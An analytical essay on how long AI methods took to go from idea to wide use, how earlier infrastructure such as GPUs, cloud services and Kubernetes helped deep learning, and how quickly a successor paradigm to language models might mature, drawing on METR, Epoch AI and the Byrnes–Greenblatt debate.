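| Method | First idea | Convincing demonstration | First product in wide use | Years to product, from idea / from demonstration | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 1986, *Nature* paper | 1996, cheque readers | 26 / 10 | Trains nearly all leading AI |
| Deep networks for photographs | 1989, postcode reader | 2012, AlexNet | 2013, Google photo search | 24 / 1 | Routine |
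| Transformer language models | 2017, translation paper | 2020, GPT-3 | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 / 2.5 | Leading approach, still improving fast |
| Diffusion models | 2015, first paper | 2020, simplified training | 2022, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion | 7 / 2 | Standard for images and video |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 1992, TD-Gammon | 2013, Atari games | 2022, part of ChatGPT's training | 30 / 9 | A main stage in training LLMs |
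| Written reasoning | 2021, scratchpads | 2022, worked examples | 2024, o1 | 3 / 3 | Standard in leading models |
| Expert systems | 1965, DENDRAL | 1979, Mycin test | 1980, XCON | 15 / 1 | Survive in narrow uses |
| Driverless cars | 1987, motorway van | 2005, desert race | 2020, Waymo in Phoenix | 33 / 15 | Taxi services in some cities |
| Neural Turing machine | 2014, first paper | 2016, *Nature* paper | None | over 12 / over 10 | Largely abandoned |

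Some entries are generous. XCON served a single company, and a taxi service in one city is hardly wide use.

The median time from demonstration to wide use was just under three years. The median from first idea to wide use was between 15 and 24 years, depending on whether the neural Turing machine ever comes into wide use. Bouchard and Byrnes start counting from different points, so both could find support in these nine rows.

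The short figure needs more caution than the long one, because people looking back tend to choose a demonstration close to the product as the convincing one. The 2016 *Nature* paper on neural Turing machines impressed many readers at the time. The nine cases are also a hand-picked mixture, the first two overlap, and three of the successes relied on the transformer or on ChatGPT. They illustrate how much histories vary, but they can't be used to calculate a reliable average.

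### Where 7, 41 and 73 years come from

The three figures in the 2025 debate all describe neural networks. They differ because each one starts and stops at a different kind of event.

Byrnes's **7 years** run from 2018, the year of GPT-1, to 2025, the year of GPT-5 and of the debate. The starting point is late. Counting to 2025 gives 8 years from the transformer (2017), 11 from attention (2014), and 22 from the 2003 paper in which Bengio and colleagues described a neural network that predicted the next word. The end point is the year the two of them were arguing rather than a milestone in the technology, so the same count from 2018 would have given 4 years in 2022 and gives 8 today.

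The seven years also cover more than one method. Language models in 2025 owed much of their skill to trained reasoning, which no language model had in 2018. If reasoning models are a new paradigm, as ARC Prize thinks, Byrnes's example shows two paradigms arriving in quick succession, the second built on the first, rather than one obscure idea maturing in seven years.

Bouchard counted 41 years from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, which she dated to 2011. The AlexNet contest and paper were both in 2012, so the figure should be 42. Counting from 1986, when researchers first saw what backpropagation could do for neural networks, would give 26 years to AlexNet, or 10 to the cheque readers. AlexNet is also an odd endpoint for a measure of wide use, because it was a contest entry that persuaded other researchers to take deep networks seriously. Byrnes would start his count there, since he counts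 from when a method stops being obscure.

She also mentioned 73 years, from 1943 to AlphaGo's victory in 2016. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple on-off units could carry out logical operations. Their networks did not learn, and no electronic computer existed to run them. Besides deep networks, AlphaGo used reinforcement learning and a method of searching through possible moves, neither of which appears in the 1943 paper. AlphaGo's victory came just over two years after DeepMind's Atari paper. Most of the 73 years were therefore spent developing computers and several further ideas.

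None of the three periods measures how long a technology took to mature. The 7-year period ends before anyone has established that the technology is dependable, and the other two begin before anyone had shown that it worked. Bouchard said much the same about her own figures, suggesting that perhaps none of the comparisons was apt.

The two researchers' timelines that she added are forecasts. LeCun said in 2024 that his own plan for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, which means at least 12 years from his 2022 paper. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, eight years after his plan. Bouchard treated these as goals and thought that inventors tend to be too hopeful. Byrnes answered that they can also be too pessimistic, citing Wilbur Wright, who guessed that powered flight was fifty years away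 and flew two years later.

### Whether language models have matured

If LLMs were mature by now, we would know how long they took to mature. The results of late 2026 don't settle whether they are.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by their 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

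The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the rate of improvement changed by less than 10% however it treated the uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. But if those estimates were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. If the new tasks have the same weakness, the 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours.

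Even an exact figure would describe a model that fails half of such tasks, and a computer can mark these tasks. METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside a company are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The gap is wide, but OpenAI's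 success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, still under half, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

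A technology can be dependable and still improve enormously, so rapid improvement is ambiguous evidence of whether it is mature. Amazon's S3 grew more than a hundred thousandfold after businesses had come to depend on it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Methods that change this quickly may be unfinished, but they could already be dependable.

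How long LLMs take to mature depends on what people want them to do. For drafting text or code that a person then checks, they were arguably ready by the time of ChatGPT, about four years after GPT-1. They are still not ready for long projects that nobody checks, more than eight years after GPT-1, so the total time is still unknown. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months suggests that the remaining wait may be short. Driverless cars improved just as suddenly between 2004 and 2005, but then took fifteen years to handle the rare cases. However, a bad draft does far less harm than a crash, so developers can release language models earlier and learn from the failures.

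## How much earlier infrastructure helped deep learning, and what carries over

Byrnes had no measurements showing that tools built for big data and the cloud sped up deep learning, but deep learning researchers described in detail the machines and services they used. Their accounts confirm that some of these tools helped. In other cases, the crucial equipment came from video games or supercomputing. Tools tuned to ordinary neural networks also held back at least one new kind of network.

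### Photographs and text from the web

ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned from, relied on two services that nobody had built for neural networks. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, described how they made it:

1. They took a list of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
2. They typed each noun and its synonyms into several image search engines, in five languages, and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures per noun.
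3. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the candidates. Several people voted on each picture, with more votes for hard categories such as Burmese cats.

By 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and 99.7% of the labels in a sample were correct. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked which pictures belonged in each category. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005, a few months before S3, so ImageNet is an early example of deep learning benefiting from a cloud-era service.

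*Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), a talk about the history of ImageNet, estimates that one person working without a break would need 600 million seconds, or 19 years, to check 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 nouns three times, at two images a second. Mechanical Turk didn't save that much time, because hundreds of people could have worked at once, as the same slide allows. A hundred people working eight hours a day would have finished in about seven months and, at 10 dollars an hour, cost about 1.7 million dollars. A large company could have paid that, but a university group probably couldn't, so Mechanical Turk may have affected who could build ImageNet more than whether it could be built.

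Language models depended on the web even more. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007, gives away copies of billions of web pages. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Common Crawl supplied 60% of the text the model processed in training. That text passed through three systems from the big-data and cloud years. Common Crawl gathers pages with Nutch, the crawler from which Hadoop grew, and stores them on S3. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes and used Spark to find near-duplicate pages.

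For GPT-2, OpenAI collected 8 million pages itself by following links that Reddit users recommended. These came to only 40 gigabytes, a fourteenth of what it later got from Common Crawl. It could have built a larger crawler instead of using Common Crawl, but nobody has estimated how much time that would have taken.

### Cloud machines, containers and Kubernetes

*Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016), by four OpenAI staff members including AlexNet's co-author Ilya Sutskever, calls good infrastructure "a multiplier on progress". It describes an experiment that began on one GPU, moved to 60, and within a few weeks needed almost 1,600 GPUs in Amazon's cloud. A laboratory that used only its own machines would have had to buy that many GPUs or wait. Amazon had agreed to donate a large amount of computing to OpenAI. Each job on OpenAI's Kubernetes cluster ran in a Docker container, which preserved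 a copy of the code.

The clusters grew quickly. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes one with more than 2,500 machines in Microsoft's cloud. *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes infrastructure that supported large models such as GPT-3, CLIP (which matches pictures to captions) and DALL·E (which makes pictures from descriptions), as well as many small experiments for OpenAI's research on how models improve with size. Researchers could move from a small experiment to a large one without changing their code.

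These posts are good evidence that Kubernetes was useful but fitted the work imperfectly. In 2018, OpenAI ran its largest jobs without Kubernetes and managed the cloud machines directly. Data moved between machines at 10 to 15 gigabits a second, but at only about 2 gigabits through the networking software OpenAI used with Kubernetes. Its engineers had to find and fix a series of such problems as the cluster grew.

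By 2021 the largest jobs used few of Kubernetes' features. Each job filled whole machines, so Kubernetes didn't need to fit small containers together on them. Kubernetes can replace a failed container while the others keep running, which suits a website, but one failure in a large training job stops the whole job, and it has to restart from its last saved state. Also, if two experiments each needed the entire cluster, Kubernetes might give half of it to each, and neither could start. OpenAI eventually solved this with an add-on that starts all parts of a job together.

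The machines in these jobs exchanged results through MPI, a standard from 1990s supercomputing for passing messages between computers. Some of the software behind GPT-3-era research was therefore older than the cloud and came from scientists who simulated weather and nuclear explosions.

CNCF's *OpenAI* (2018), a promotional case study by the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, says in its summary that the time needed to launch and scale an experiment fell to two or three days, from two or three months. Christopher Berner, then OpenAI's head of infrastructure, describes a smaller gain in the same article. One researcher got an experiment running in two or three days and scaled it to hundreds of GPUs in a week or two, which Berner thought would previously have taken a couple of months. Comparing two months with one or two weeks is fairer, and gives a speedup of perhaps four to nine times.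 This estimate is based on a single experiment, and Berner also credited software that OpenAI had written on top of Kubernetes.

In *On OpenAI's Kubernetes Cluster*, Rickard compares Kubernetes with the main alternative, a supercomputing scheduler called Slurm. As a former Kubernetes engineer he admits to bias, but he thinks Kubernetes is easier for developers and saves them from building features that Slurm lacks. In 2022, however, an international group used Slurm on a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. Kubernetes probably saved OpenAI's researchers a good deal of trouble, but it wasn't necessary for training language models of that size.

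### Gaming cards against sixteen thousand processor cores

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards, without a cluster or the cloud. Training took five to six days. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he split the network between them. He also wrote the low-level code himself. The size of the network depended mainly on the cards' memory and on how long the team was willing to wait for training to finish.

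Google was trying a different approach at about the same time. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network trained on 10 million unlabelled pictures from the internet, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Some of its units learned to respond to human faces and others to cats. Jeff Dean, one of the researchers, had helped to create MapReduce, so Google's experience with large clusters carried over through people as well as software.

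In 2013 a group at Stanford, with one member from Nvidia, repeated the experiment much more cheaply by training a similar network on three machines with four GPUs each (Coates, Huval and colleagues, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*).

| System | Hardware | Training time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 GPUs in one computer | 5–6 days | 60 million |
| Le and colleagues | 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines | 3 days | about 1 billion |
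| Coates and colleagues, smaller network | 12 GPUs in 3 machines | about 2 days | over 1 billion |
| Coates and colleagues, larger network | 64 GPUs in 16 machines | about 3 days | over 11 billion |

Coates and colleagues explained why they could not simply run MapReduce-style software on a cluster of GPUs. If each GPU trained its own copy of a neural network with 250 million weights on a share of the pictures, the copies would have to exchange corrections regularly, and each set of corrections would take up a gigabyte. A GPU could compute the corrections for one picture in milliseconds, but sending them over an ordinary office network took at least 8 seconds, so the GPUs would have spent nearly all their time waiting. The group instead divided one neural network among the GPUs and connected the machines with InfiniBand, a supercomputing network that could in principle move a gigabyte in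 about a seventh of a second. They used MPI to send the messages.

This comparison is unusually clean because the two groups did nearly the same task with different equipment, and it counts against the idea that big-data infrastructure was decisive in 2012. But clusters of ordinary processors were still useful. In another test from the same period, Google's cluster trained a modest-sized speech-recognition network in less than a tenth of the time one GPU took.

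More computing power also failed to produce a better network. In the Stanford tests, the best unit in the smaller network could tell whether a picture contained a face 88.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% in the network with 11 billion weights. For cats, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.4%, and guessing would have scored 64.7%. Coates and colleagues concluded that they had not yet found the right combination of algorithm and design. AlexNet had less than a hundredth as many weights as the larger network, but it learned from labelled pictures and worked far better.

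The 2012 breakthrough relied on gaming cards and labelled web pictures. Cloud machines and cluster software became important later, when researchers had a method that improved with size and wanted to run it on thousands of chips.

### When the tools fit only one kind of method

The GPU is a better example of tool reuse than anything from the cloud, because games companies had no interest in neural networks. The reuse was also lucky. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely in sequence and fetches data through a narrow channel, so it is poorly suited to training a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and needs a great deal of data at once. Hooker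 thinks unsuitable hardware explains much of the roughly thirty-year gap between the main algorithms and their acceptance. Hardware surely contributed, but researchers before 2009 also lacked ImageNet, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was due to hardware alone.

Her history also covers an earlier paradigm change within AI. Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked with hand-written rules, and their favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical expressions. Japan's government paid for computers designed around logic programming. Little of this was useful for neural networks. They were cumbersome to write in LISP, and most people who tried them used general languages such as C++ instead. Good software made for neural networks became available only in the 2000s. The tools most closely tied to the old paradigm were thus the least useful for neural networks, and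 titotal expected the same to happen to today's AI tools when the paradigm next changes.

A more recent case shows in detail how the problem arises. Capsule networks, the 2017 design from Hinton's group, were meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, worked with them and described why they ran badly on existing software:

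1. **What engineers had tuned.** A library such as PyTorch, or Google's similar TensorFlow, breaks a network down into standard operations. Two of the most common are multiplying grids of numbers and convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. For each operation, the library has a hand-tuned routine, called a kernel, which expects the data in one of a few arrangements in memory.
2. **What capsule networks needed.** A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units that outputs several numbers, describing for instance the position and angle of an object's part. Where an ordinary convolution multiplies pairs of numbers, the capsule version multiplies pairs of small grids. The libraries had no kernel for this.
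3. **What happened when software wrote the kernel.** Some programs could generate kernels automatically, but only for small pieces of code. In one test on an ordinary convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. In another, the program beat a hand-written kernel after 17 minutes, but a full network may need many kernels.
4. **What the workaround cost.** The best available solution was to assemble the capsule operation from kernels that already existed. To get the data into the arrangements those kernels expected, the computer had to copy and rearrange about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

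The same operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, so the mathematics was feasible. But nearly all researchers used GPUs or TPUs, where an unusual idea looked slow from the first experiment. Barham and Isard argued that engineers were making this worse by optimizing five-year-old designs, because the resulting kernels were fast but inflexible.

A researcher could also write the missing kernel by hand, but *The Next 700 Accelerated Layers* (Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues, 2019) notes that this often took a lot of engineering and still produced slow code. The paper presents a tool that automates the work. In a short project at Princeton, Nair and Jiang (2018) removed part of the handicap by using an early version of the tool to train a capsule network 2.2 times faster, as reported in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*.

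Capsule networks may have failed because they were a worse idea than their supporters hoped, and not because of poor tools. Automatic kernel-writing has improved since 2019, and PyTorch has included it since 2023, but interest in capsule networks has not revived. Their history still shows how poor tools can hinder a new design, and a successor to LLMs would face the same problem if today's libraries lacked its basic operations.

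### Getting an unusual method to run fast

State-space models faced a similar obstacle and got past it. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each word. In its simplest form, the update is

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the current word in numerical form, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, *a*ₜ controls how much of that summary to keep, and *b*ₜ controls how much of the new word to add. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the amount of computation.

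Early versions used the same *a* and *b* for every word. This allowed a mathematical shortcut that GPUs handled well, but the model could not keep a name in memory while dropping a "the". In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which both quantities depend on the word. The change made the model much better with language but ruled out the shortcut. The updates now seemed to have to run one after another, and the obvious program wasted time writing huge intermediate results to the GPU's main memory.

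Gu and Dao wrote a kernel to deal with both problems. It combined the updates in groups, so the chip could work on many at once, and kept the intermediate results in a small, fast memory close to the processors. It ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard PyTorch version. The next year they changed the model itself. By slightly restricting *a*, they turned most of the work into multiplying large grids of numbers, which made the central step another two to eight times faster. By late 2025, Nvidia and IBM had both released language models that combined Mamba's layers with a few attention layers from the transformer.

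Coates and colleagues had used the same approach in 2013. Their first program reached 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then rearranged the network so that blocks of neighbouring units took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second. In both cases, researchers changed a method to suit the chip. This requires people who understand both the mathematics and the hardware well, and a method that can be changed without losing what made it attractive.

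AI software has also proved useful well outside AI. JAX translates ordinary numerical programs into fast code for GPUs and TPUs. Dion Häfner and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen used it in 2021 to run a simulation of the world's oceans that contained no neural network. With 16 GPUs, they matched the speed of a conventional program running as more than 2,000 parallel processes. This supports Byrnes's side of the argument about code libraries. But an ocean model, like a neural network, repeats the same arithmetic across large grids of numbers. JAX would help much less with a method that makes long chains of decisions, each depending on the last.

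The chips have become more specialised since Hooker wrote. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second when it multiplies grids of low-precision numbers, but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary arithmetic. A method that cannot use grid multiplication therefore runs at about one-sixteenth of the chip's top speed. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers.

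*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends Hooker's worry to transformers, arguing that hardware built for them could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it at once instead of writing word by word. The general point is reasonable, but text diffusion is a poor example. Most such models use a transformer to do the refining, so the chips suit them well. In 2025 the company Inception Labs ran one on standard Nvidia chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second, faster than most conventional language models of the time.

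Research can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, partly to give manufacturers a reason to make them. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, and notes that it pays for itself only if people will use it for more than three years. A company is unlikely to take that risk for a method supported by only one paper.

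Unusual methods have also gained from better hardware, though far less than transformers have. Even without its matrix-multiplication units, the A100 is about twelve times as fast as one of the cards on which Krizhevsky trained AlexNet. The inventor of an unusual method can now rent better equipment by the hour than anyone had in 2012. But the method may still look hopeless beside transformers, even when it is progressing quickly by past standards. This could delay a successor if funders compare it with the best current product instead of with earlier prototypes.

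### Why using a tool does not show how much time it saved

Measuring how much time a tool saved requires estimating how long the work would have taken without it, which no one can observe. Hooker has the same problem with hardware and finds it "hard to model the counterfactual" of how an idea would have fared on different chips.

The first of three common mistakes in judging how much a tool helped is to assume that researchers would have had nothing without it. Without Kubernetes, OpenAI would probably have used Slurm or written more of its own software, so Kubernetes should be compared with those alternatives.

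Another mistake is to assume that speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by as much. If a task takes up a share *p* of a project's time and a tool makes that task *s* times faster, the project takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its original time. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel 23% faster, and that this shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1%. By the formula, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Similarly, if Kubernetes cut the time to scale up an experiment from two months to two weeks, a project that had taken a year would still take about ten and a half months.

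The third is to forget that work often has to wait for several things at once. If a method needs labelled data that will take three years to collect and chips that are five years away, a tool that halves the data collection time won't make the method possible any sooner. ImageNet was available by 2009, three years before AlexNet. Had it appeared a year later, AlexNet might still have arrived at the same time, since Krizhevsky's network was already close to the limits of what his graphics cards could handle.

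People can misjudge how much time AI tools save them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Afterwards, the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with Berner's "couple of months".

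A similar trial could measure the value of infrastructure by giving researchers comparable projects and randomly assigning them either containers and a managed cluster or older tools. A cheaper option would be to compare laboratories that adopted Kubernetes in different years and check whether each one's experiments sped up after it switched. The laboratories that switched first may also have had more money and better engineers, so the comparison would need to use changes within each laboratory rather than differences between them.

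Neither study would show how much today's AI tools will help with a method nobody has invented. The nearest substitute is to test the tools on existing methods that differ from the transformer to varying degrees, such as state-space models, capsule networks and programs that search for logical rules. Some teams would build them with PyTorch, JAX and GPUs, and others with only general-purpose tools. If the AI tools saved a lot of time on state-space models and almost none on the rule-searching programs, forecasters could roughly estimate how quickly the benefit shrinks as methods become less like the transformer. Because the teams would start from published designs, the experiment could measure how much the tools help with engineering, but not with the research that comes before it.

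## Arguments that the next paradigm would mature faster or slower

Forecasters disagree mostly about whether a successor to LLMs could use the computing power that companies have already bought, how much research would remain once it looked promising, and whether people would still be the ones doing that research. They disagree less about how much engineering old tools would save, which could be measured by trying those tools on new methods.

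### Computing power that already exists

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that needing a new paradigm might not delay AGI by much. He thinks most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into making models bigger, and that companies now have the equipment for this. If somebody invented a new method in 2030, a leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. (He also uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to estimate how soon the invention will come, but that concerns the wait for the idea.)

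If the next method can be scaled up faster than the transformer was, the time saved depends on how much of the transformer's development went into scaling up. About 5.4 years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. If scaling up took 3.5 of those years and would take only 0.5 for the next method, the other 1.9 years of work would remain, for a total of 2.4 years. If scaling up took only 1.5 of the 5.4 years, 3.9 years of other work would remain, and the total would be 4.4 years.

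The larger share is close to the maximum the dates allow. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with more than 10,000 times as much computation as Google's team had used for the largest original transformer just under three years earlier. OpenAI then spent much of the next two and a half years on research into how to make a model follow requests.

Even the growth up to GPT-3 required more than obtaining chips. In 2017 nobody knew that language models would keep improving as they grew. In January 2020, OpenAI published the key measurements, which showed that errors fell predictably with more data, computation and weights. The developers of a new method would have to establish that it also improves with scale, by training it at many sizes and fixing whatever went wrong at each. If this took 1.5 years instead of 0.5, the total in the first example would be 3.4 years. All of these totals are for reaching something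 like ChatGPT, which was well short of AGI.

Alexander's claim about the equipment is better supported. AI chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of what five leading developers were using in December 2025.

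| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

With one million chips, a company could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their top speed could repeat GPT-3's training in about a day. If OpenAI had given a new method 5% of its chips, the method would have had about 87,000, slightly more than Epoch AI lists for the world's largest data centre in August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world's stock of 20 million chips would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

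These figures weaken Bouchard's argument that most researchers could not afford to test a brain-sized idea. She estimated the brain's computing power at about one exaflop, which is roughly what 1,000 H100s deliver at the precision neural networks use. At $3 per chip per hour, running them for a week would cost about $500,000. That is too much for most university groups but not for a well-funded start-up.

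Training could still be a problem if her estimate is right. A brain working at one exaflop for thirty years performs about 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. But in a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a thousandth of an exaflop would be enough to match the brain. The lifetime total would then be about a five-hundredth of that training run.

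The existing chips might help less than the totals suggest, because the H100-equivalent measures arithmetic that suits neural networks. A method that could not use matrix multiplication would get only about a thirtieth as much computation from an H100. But Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He notes that LeCun expects the successor to LLMs to come from within deep learning, whereas the critic Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

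Most of the chips are also in use. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026, chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. A company developing a new paradigm would have to take chips away from products that customers are paying for, or outbid others for new ones.

LLMs also had a head start of this kind. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games, and could easily switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital. By the same paper's count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

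A successor would start with more computing capacity, but it could not count on another thousandfold increase. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the capacity sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year. So a method that needs no more than today's stock of chips could scale up quickly, but one that needs a hundred times that stock would have to wait almost five years, even if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

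Alexander has another reason to expect a short delay. He thinks companies already have proposals for new paradigms but will not risk an unproven one while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try those proposals, after which progress would resume where it left off.

Reasoning models, which accounted for much of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4, are only a partial precedent because they were an addition to LLMs. A company choosing among unrelated proposals would have to tell good ideas from bad ones while all of them ran slowly on unsuitable software, as capsule networks did. An estimate of a few months seems reasonable for an architecture similar to the transformer but optimistic for anything else.

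### Why Byrnes starts the clock late

Byrnes expects the final stretch to be even shorter, for a different reason. In 2025 he argued that AGI would come from a "brain-like" method that nobody has worked out yet. Between the point where this method first looks impressive and superintelligence, he expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. Fifteen people could do that in two years, which is also his upper figure for the calendar time. His argument goes roughly as follows:

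1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of only about 25,000 genes, so the core of intelligence must be fairly simple.
2. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody had to redesign the brain for each new job.
3. A machine with a similar algorithm would also teach itself new jobs, so its developers would not have to engineer each skill separately.
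4. Once the algorithm works, then, little development remains.

This explains the end of the process. Byrnes leaves out the beginning because he thinks a brain-like system would develop differently from LLMs, which became useful early because they learn to imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would look like a toy for most of its development, and few people will pay attention to a new system until it does something that LLMs cannot. Nearly all the hard research would therefore come before the last obscure paper.

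Byrnes also cares about how much warning people would get. He estimates that someone who began to prepare only when the new method was plainly impressive would have two years or less. This doesn't mean that AGI is near, since he guessed in 2025 that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. He also admitted that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works.

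Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years has no precedent in the history of computing. Yahoo put ten times as much work into making Hadoop dependable, and its engineers had a published description of a working system to follow. Byrnes could answer that Hadoop could not learn the rest of its job by itself. That is fair if the cortex works as he thinks, but it makes his estimate depend almost entirely on a theory of the brain that nobody has yet turned into a useful machine.

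### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects a slower transition of between six months and a few years, with some chance that it takes about a decade. He points out that modern LLMs also have a simple core, which someone could explain in thirty pages, but they took many years to develop.

He expects weaker versions to come first, before anyone has found the most efficient form of the algorithm. Byrnes agreed that they would exist but thought they would not impress anybody, so they would come before his starting point. Another commenter argued that evolution built the brain through many improvements, each useful by itself, which suggests that partial copies would be useful too. But a further reply noted that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors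 built a series of cruder engines that worked.

Greenblatt also expects developers to mix the new method with LLMs, so that its early gains would blend into existing trends. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He imagined giving Alice a module that makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in similar situations. He thinks the module would get in the way of her learning, since without it she can ask Bob what he means. Greenblatt replied that LLMs learn more than phrases from imitation. Training them on code, for example, makes them better at other kinds of work.

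Past cases support Greenblatt's view that new methods would be mixed with existing ones. Reinforcement learning developed separately from language models and is now a main stage in training them, and Nvidia and IBM combined Mamba's layers with attention instead of choosing between them. But both methods belong to the same broad family as LLMs, so they are weak evidence about a method as different as the one Byrnes has in mind.

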